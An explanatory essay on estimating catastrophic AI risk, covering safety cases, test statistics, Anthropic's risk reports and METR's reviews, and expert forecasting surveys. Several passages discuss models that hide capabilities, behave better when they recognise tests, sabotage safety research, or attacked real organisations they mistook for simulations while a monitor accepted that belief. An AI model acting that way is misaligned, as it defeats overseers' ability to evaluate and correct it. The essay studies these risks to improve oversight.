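The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they develop scenarios, test the model and carry out risk modelling. They then estimate the probability and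 severity of the harm and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk that they set in advance.

On paper, the code supplies much of what SaferAI's researchers found missing from companies' frameworks. But it allows estimates in words as well as numbers and lets companies choose their own criteria, so a company could comply with a rating as vague as Anthropic's "low".

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers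 must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

This threshold is far below OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. A low threshold brings more events under scrutiny, some of which could be early warnings of worse ones. However, the single-incident rule excludes the accumulation of smaller accidents that worries Jackson. A thousand unrelated accidents costing $50 million each would add up to $50 billion, and none would qualify.

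The word "foreseeable" creates a difficulty similar to the one in the Navy's rule about acts of God. A legislature can hardly punish a company for failing to assess a danger nobody could have imagined, but companies must still decide which unprecedented dangers count as foreseeable. The law also sets no maximum acceptable probability for the dangers they do assess.

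## Can a safety case rule out a rare disaster?

Anyone who sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe then has to find out whether a model meets it. If a regulator set the limit at 1 in 100,000 per year, a company would submit a safety case, and the most obvious evidence in it would be a long series of tests in which nothing went wrong.

### How far a clean test record goes

If a system has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure is below 1 in 333 per trial. Supporting the claim that it is below 1 in 100,000, with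 the same confidence, takes about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 474,000 with one.

In 1993 two pairs of researchers examined what this means for safety-critical software. Aviation regulators expect the most critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. A clean test long enough to show this would last three billion hours, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, concluded that nobody could measure such low failure rates by testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if engineers know only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000.

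Regulators approve aircraft software anyway, largely because engineers follow strict standards for writing and checking it, and airliners have an excellent safety record. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much safety work is enough.

AI companies can run far more trials than aircraft makers, but people also use their models far more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four break-ins and nothing worse. If the search was reliable, the rule of three puts the chance of anything worse below about 1 in 160 million per transcript. That limit still allows for about six worse events in a billion more transcripts of the same kind. A clean record therefore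 gives little assurance unless the tests outnumber the later uses several times over. The limit also depends on the search finding everything, which Anthropic's first search did not.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, and then no number of clean tests would help. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's alignment tests could detect a problem in a model that might know it was being tested.

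### The Space Shuttle and the reactor study

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. He compared NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman remarked that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

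The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before that day. This record was consistent with any risk up to about 1 in 8, so it couldn't settle the dispute. Even at a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights is 79%. Supporting the managers' number would have taken about 300,000 safe flights. The programme ended in 2011 with two Shuttles lost in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights is 39% if the engineers were right, and about one in a million if the managers were.

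The engineers had no large trials to draw on either. The night before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at the company that made the booster rockets warned against flying in the cold, relying mostly on judgment and a few worrying results. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their position with that of people who warn about AI. It argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. One objection is that any sufficiently terrible prediction, however improbable, would then block almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people have claimed are far from tiny.

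Nuclear engineers tried to calculate risks they couldn't observe. In 1975, a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a reactor safety study, known as WASH-1400, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The team listed events that could start an accident, traced each one through the plant's safety systems, and multiplied the chances that those systems would fail. They estimated that the chance of a core melting was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

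Three years later, a review panel could not say whether that number was too high or too low, but it was sure the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. American plants had run for a few hundred reactor-years by then, so at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melted core would have been around 2%. The accident made the panel's doubts look reasonable, though a single accident can't show that the estimate was wrong.

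The study was still useful because it had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as major sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Its analysis of how a plant could fail proved more reliable than its final probability estimate.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculation like Rasmussen's gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for the worst risks this assumption can matter more than the calculation. The theory may be mistaken, the model may leave something out, or somebody may have made an arithmetical error. The full probability has two parts:

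P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if a safety argument is right and 2% if it is wrong, and there is a 5% chance that it is wrong. The total chance of disaster is then 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.0011, which is about 1 in 900. The possibility that the argument is wrong accounts for 91% of that.

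This changes which improvements are worth making:

| Change to the example | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 913 |
| The argument gives 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 999 |
| The chance that the argument is wrong falls to 2.5% | 1 in 1,670 |
| The risk if the argument is wrong falls to 0.2% | 1 in 5,130 |

Cutting the calculated risk a hundredfold barely changes the total risk. Having outsiders check the argument could nearly halve the total risk, if they find half of the errors that would have made the argument wrong. A safeguard that still works when the argument is wrong reduces the total risk much more.

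Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. Their calculation was careful, but it relied on a faulty theory in which one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The bomb released 15 megatons, and fallout reached inhabited islands.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as their test case because some people had feared that the particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have not published odds for this, but one mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. Nobody can be that sure of an argument. Even a one in a billion chance of a mistake in the reasoning would be more than 10^31 times as large as the calculated risk.

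The collider could be safe even if the argument for its safety was flawed, so the total risk also depends on how likely disaster would be if the argument failed. Cosmic rays with more energy than the machine can produce have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, which was a second reason for confidence in the collider. But nothing in the past resembles the repeated release of systems more capable than people, so when a safety argument for AI fails, there is less other evidence that the systems are safe.

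The 5% and the 2% in the example are guesses, and a critic could make any project look dangerous by choosing larger numbers. The formula can't settle such a dispute. But anyone who accepts the original 1 in 10,000 as the whole risk is guessing too, because they assume the chance of a serious error is close to zero.

### Safeguards that fail together

Adding safeguards can reduce the risk that remains when an argument fails. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 occasions. But if a single cause defeats all three 2% of the time, they fail together at least once in 50 occasions, even though each still fails only 10% of the time overall.

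A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. If the failures were independent, it would reduce the chance of total failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but with the shared cause the chance stays at about 1 in 50. A fourth safeguard that the shared cause can't affect would reduce it to about 1 in 490, even if it also fails 10% of the time. Testing one safeguard at a time would never reveal the shared cause. Engineers would have to test all the safeguards together about 150 times, without seeing them all fail, to rule out a shared cause this common with 95% confidence.

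In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled several emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back each other up. Operators kept the core covered with water by other means.

Programs can share causes of failure that are harder to see. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test inputs, different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the students found the same parts of the problem difficult. A company that uses one AI model to check another should expect the two to make some of the same mistakes, particularly if it trained both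 in the same way. Anthropic found this in 2026, when a model mistakenly believed it was attacking a simulation and a monitor accepted that belief.

### How Anthropic reaches "low"

Anthropic began publishing long written arguments about the catastrophic risks from its models in October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. The February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) gave nearly the same rating for sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

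The February edition also explains what the rating measures. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems. It gives priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of such a catastrophe by half or more. For example, an AI model might corrupt safety research, and the harm would come later. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 4% without sabotage, and there were a 1% chance of sabotage that raised it to 6%. The possibility of sabotage would then add 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000, to the overall chance of catastrophe. A reader who saw only the words "very low" couldn't tell whether they described the chance of sabotage or the chance of catastrophe it adds.

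Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) widens the category from sabotage to "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. The report makes a more formal argument, with eight numbered claims, and divides up the total harm that misaligned models would be expected to cause. Some of the harm could come from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose, which the report rates as a low risk (Claim 8). Some could come by routes that Anthropic has not thought of, but the report claims that its threat modelling is sufficient (Claim 7). The report divides the rest by kind of misalignment. "Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in some.

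| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Splitting up the harm in this way makes the argument much easier to criticise, because a reader can see which judgment supports which conclusion. But the probabilities are given in words, so readers have to choose numbers before they can combine them. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and "somewhat likely" to mean 75%, which gives a 1 in 4,000 chance that severe, pervasive misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards. Another might reasonably read them as 5% and 60%, which gives a 1 in 50 chance. Both could agree with every sentence in that row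 and still disagree about the risk by a factor of 80.

Several of the claims depend on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to deliberately undermine the methods it relies on to evaluate models and limit their harm. Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment, which is good evidence that there isn't any if models lack this ability, but much weaker evidence if they have it.

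The argument for Claim 3, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, shows how much this matters. Anthropic gives four reasons:

- It did not find such misalignment in earlier models.
- It has deliberately designed training to produce misaligned models, and what it learned makes unknown misalignment somewhat unlikely.
- It thinks the training these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced the problem.
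- Its alignment tests suggest that the problem is unlikely.

None of these is strong enough alone to justify "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. Suppose each would wrongly clear a badly misaligned model one time in four. If their errors were independent, all four would clear it only one time in 256. But each depends to some degree on Anthropic's ability to notice bad behaviour. If there were a 5% chance that the model could hide its behaviour well enough to defeat all four, they would all clear it at least one time in 20.

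Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review may well catch mistakes, but it isn't an independent check on whether Claude is misaligned.

Claim 5, about safeguards, treats reversible and irreversible harm separately. For most reversible harm, Anthropic reasons that a model would probably have to make several attempts, that people would notice at least one of them, and that they could then stop the rest. Every step has to hold, and if there were four independent steps that each held 90% of the time, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. The argument also assumes that people can recover from the first successful attempt. Anthropic therefore needs a separate argument for irreversible harm, where planning on the typical course of events is most dangerous.

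Claim 7 is the hardest to support with evidence. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model that undermines safety research, operates outside the company's control, or distorts decisions within a major government. It argues that it looked carefully and found no other serious routes. The Navy's pessimistic times had the same weakness, since they left out failures that no expert expected. None of the eight routes quite matches the 2026 test incidents, in which models attacked real organisations that they mistook for simulated ones. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, so the list may still cover every serious route to catastrophe, but they show that models can fail in ways their developers had not planned for.

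Anthropic states four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to detect and do more damage than Anthropic expects. These limitations overlap, so a single cause could weaken several claims at once. For example, a model that often recognised tests could make the alignment tests too reassuring, make context-dependent misalignment harder to find, and hide a sudden change in ability.

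Anthropic raised the overall rating to "low" in August and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic thought the evidence might still support "very low", and raised the rating mainly because it had become less certain. This is a sensible response to the possibility that a safety argument is wrong. In the earlier example, if the chance that the argument is wrong rises from 5% to 10%, the total risk roughly doubles, to about 1 in 480, even though the argument still gives 1 in 10,000.

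### What METR accepted and what it didn't

METR has reviewed each round of Anthropic's reports and has repeatedly accepted the conclusion while criticising the argument for it. One section of the February edition concluded that AI that automates research and development posed a very low risk of catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had said that the model couldn't do their work, a sample that small would be consistent with up to about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing.

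METR (2026) also objected to how Anthropic framed the survey, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and noted that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

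In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August edition's argument about misalignment for METR and reached a similar conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

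So METR agreed with Anthropic's central estimate but did not agree that the argument ruled out a much worse outcome. The headline "METR agrees risk is low" would be accurate, but it would cover only the base case.

METR's reason for agreeing also gets weaker with every more capable model. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety argument: the system can't cause the harm (inability), it could but safeguards prevent it (control), or it could but won't (trustworthiness). METR mostly accepted an inability argument, as it had in part a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The August edition covers models up to 15 July, more than three months before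 Jurkovic and colleagues published their review.

The October review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions.

METR had much more access for two publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up. In its public report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two.

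Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a fair statement of the base case, but it left out a substantial chance that they had already passed the threshold. If the true factor followed a bell curve centred on 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, for instance, that chance would be 31%. An early warning is only useful if a company acts on a chance like that, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

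Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid giving away information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

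Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned about this six weeks earlier. She thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore wants outside investigators to spend less time checking safety cases and more time producing new evidence, and to publish that evidence as fully as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She also doubts that anyone can put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster. If she is right, even a good safety case for today's models would need a short expiry date.

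### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried to measure how confident a reader should be in a safety case. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a template argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. The method requires the argument to be logically complete. Its users are also expected to search actively for doubts, called defeaters, and can assign a probability to each part of the argument.

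They distinguish the probability in a claim from confidence in the claim. If a forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20 predicts sunshine, the forecast has 95% confidence. Similarly, a reader might have only 95% confidence in the argument of a safety case whose conclusion is that a system is safe. Ord and colleagues would call the other 5% the chance that the argument is unsound.

The test covered a small fragment of the safety case with seven components, all of which had to be true. Reaching 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in every component. If the components are independent, multiplying the seven probabilities gives about 95%. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of about 5%, which is an upper limit even if the doubts are related. With 95% confidence in each of seven independent components, confidence in the fragment would be only about 70%.

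When the possible outcome is a catastrophe, 95% confidence in the safety argument is far too low. If the chance of disaster is 2% when the argument is wrong, keeping the total chance below 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99.95% confidence in the argument, even if the risk is zero when the argument is right. The table shows what this would require of each component.

| Components that must all be true | Needed in each for 95% overall | Needed in each for 99.95% overall |
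|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 99.993% |
| 70 | 99.93% | 99.9993% |

Barrett and colleagues doubt that people can reach even 99.3% when a component depends on a judgment about the future, and expect a full safety case to be harder still. They leave open whether any practical method could provide enough confidence for the most serious harms. The result applies to arguments in which every component is essential. Several different arguments for the same claim could provide more confidence, because the claim would still have support if one failed, but only if the arguments don't share a weakness.

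Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the probabilities less subjective by using language models instead of experts in a Delphi exercise, in which participants give estimates separately, see a summary of each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They did this so that anyone could repeat the exercise and read the reasoning. But models trained on similar data may agree because they make the same mistakes, which would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

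Their other proposals depend less on exact numbers. They want people outside the company to try to break the argument, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They then want developers to decide which doubts to tackle first by considering how likely each one is to be justified, how much it would damage the case, and how much work it would take to resolve. Barrett and colleagues found that trying to quantify confidence improved the safety case even though the numbers were hard to defend. The reactor study was similarly more useful for its list of weak points than for its estimate of 1 in 20,000.

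They also point out that a company can choose how strong a claim to make. It could claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or only that the chance of harm above a stated size is at most a stated percentage. The more modest claim is easier to support, and relying on it can leave less total risk. Suppose a company is 80% confident in an argument that its system poses no risk, and the chance of serious harm is 10% if the argument is wrong. The total risk is then 2%. If the company is instead 98% confident in an argument that the risk is at most 1%, and the chance of serious harm is still 10% if that argument is wrong, the total risk is at most about 1.2%.

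## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to plan on?

The 10% chance of harm in the last example was invented, and no test can measure the real one. Researchers have instead asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe is. More recently, some have tried to calculate the risk from its parts, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors.

### Two groups that could not agree

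The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams. They could earn bonuses for persuading others and for guessing their answers. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

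| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups' forecasts differed most, in percentage points, on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

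This could mean the evidence is too weak to settle anything, but the format may also have contributed. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) described slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

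The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so some of the disagreement may reflect a general outlook on risk rather than specific views about AI.

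The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds format included examples of very rare events, which may have lowered answers, while a percentage scale may raise them because people rarely use it for anything below 1%. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, since they had more practice with probabilities or already held considered views. But even if the effect on them were a thousand times smaller, their answers in the two formats would still differ by a factor of 1,000.

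### The forecasts that have come due

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

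| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

None of the four results favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by more than 4 to 1. Together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they all have much the same cause, which is that AI improved faster than either group expected. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

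The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. So forecasters' records on the speed of AI can't yet show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

It does give a reason to revise the lower estimate. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI more than quadrupled when they assumed that very advanced AI arrives by 2070. That assumption now looks much more likely to hold than it did in 2022. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, which is half of the AI experts' 3%, though the experts' figure would presumably rise too.

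In 2025 the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests showed that a model already had. By the specialists' own reasoning, their unconditional estimate of 0.3% was therefore already out of date.

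### What a median hides

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

A median shows where the middle person stands but nothing about how far away the others are. Consider two invented panels of five experts:

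| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 1%, 3%, 5%, 6%, 8% | 1%, 3%, 5%, 30%, 60% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.8% | 9.2% |
| Mean | 4.6% | 19.8% |

Suppose a planner can't tell which of a panel's five experts is right and gives each the same weight. The probability to plan on is then the mean of their estimates, because each expert has a one in five chance of being right. A safeguard that would prevent a loss of $1 trillion is worth up to $46 billion on Panel A's estimates and $198 billion on Panel B's. A planner who saw only the medians would pay the same for the safeguard with either panel.

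However, a single error can distort the mean. If somebody on Panel A typed 80% instead of 8%, the mean would jump to 19% and the median would stay at 5%. Medians also have a good record on ordinary questions. In the tournament, the group median was considerably more accurate than a typical individual. The geometric mean of the odds is a compromise that gives extreme answers less influence. None of these replaces checking whether the people who gave extreme answers had reasons for them.

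Some answers in the AI Impacts survey seem careless. One group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment in any way. A different group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because humans could not control AI, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. Only about 15% of the invited researchers responded, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

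Published error bars can also mislead. The tournament report gives a 95% confidence interval for each group's median extinction forecast, and for superforecasters the top of the interval is only about twice the bottom. The interval measures how precisely the survey estimated that median, so it would stay narrow even if a few superforecasters thought extinction almost certain.

### Calculating the risk from its parts

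Asking for one number forces people to combine many judgments in their heads. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose separating the judgments. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios that represent a larger danger, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
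3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, using statistics and past incidents.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that bear on each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI able to solve test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The second step shows how small changes can compound. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises all four quantities by half, the expected damage rises to about $506 million a year.

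*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi exercise. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After a discussion led by superforecasters, they answered again.

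A single scenario can require 50 such estimates from each expert and take months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of damage and of the number of attackers and attempts were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large.

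In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. It fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but part of the decrease came from how they expressed uncertainty, often with narrower and more symmetric ranges than in the estimates without AI.

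Suppose damage from an attack without AI lies between 1 and 30, and is most likely 2. An estimator puts damage with AI between 2 and 5, most likely 3. By the Navy's formula, the average falls from 6.5 to 3.2 even though the most likely damage rises by half. AI appears to make the attack less harmful because the narrower range leaves out the most damaging cases.

### How far the ranges reach

Murray and colleagues also use the Navy's formula. They fit a PERT curve to quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage. They treat an expert's highest plausible value as a percentile, which avoids one of the old mistakes by letting the curve extend beyond that value. But the curve still has a maximum, so no simulated attack can cause more damage than that.

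Their main charts show the middle half of each distribution, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. For the human experts' ransomware estimates, the mean lies above this range, so a reader who took the bars for the plausible range would exclude the mean. The same is true of the lognormal losses at the start, where the middle half of years runs from $0.36 million to $2.75 million and the mean is $3.1 million.

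The human experts' distribution also had a heavier tail when they considered more capable AI, but the simulated experts' distribution did not. Since eight scenarios depend on simulated experts, the study probably understates the tail for the most capable AI.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge another limit: their distributions describe how unsure experts are about the average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. If experts all agreed that an attack had a 1% chance per year of causing $100 billion in damage, they would agree that the average is $1 billion. The chart would show a thin spike there, although damage in any year would be either nothing or $100 billion. The researchers conclude that they probably underestimate fat-tailed risks and that someone should model the tails separately.

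They also favoured scenarios with some historical precedent, a choice they defend for a forecast covering the next 12 months. They assumed the AI test results were accurate, and expect that the chance of an AI hiding its abilities, or of testers failing to bring them out, would have outweighed every other uncertainty in the model if they had included it. This is a quantitative example of the argument failure described in the previous section.

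They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The comparisons between scenarios and the list of places where experts disagree are more useful. Their numbers can also be publicly proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from some attack and the rise never comes, somebody has to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage could fit almost any outcome.

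### Pricing disasters nobody has seen

*Dark Speculation* deals with events that have no history, which these models do not cover. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. When scenario writers describe a new event, they move it from the third category to the second. Underwriters then estimate its frequency and cost, and the organisers add the result to a running total, publish it and begin again.

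The total loss from a category of risk follows a jump process:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

Here αt is a steady trend, σw(t) is everyday fluctuation, and each *Z* is the loss from one of the *N* catastrophes that occur by time *t*. The procedure ignores the trend and the fluctuation and considers only the losses from catastrophes. If catastrophes arrive at a rate of λ per year and the average loss from each is ξ, the expected loss is λξ per year.

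Suppose analysts write three scenarios. The first happens once in 100 years and costs $10 billion, the second once in 1,000 years and costs $500 billion, and the third once in 10,000 years and costs $20 trillion. Their expected yearly losses are $0.1 billion, $0.5 billion and $2 billion. An analyst who never thought of the third scenario would miss 77% of the total expected loss.

The writers and the underwriters work separately because a person who has spent weeks making a disaster vivid is badly placed to judge how likely it is. If the writers make a scenario more dramatic, raising its cost from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the underwriters leave its frequency at once in 1,000 years, the expected loss grows tenfold, from $0.1 billion a year to $1 billion. If the underwriters instead decide that the more extreme version would happen only once in 20,000 years, the expected loss falls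 to $0.05 billion a year. The procedure corrects exaggeration only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If they are as anxious as the writers, it can lead to an unjustified ban on AI.

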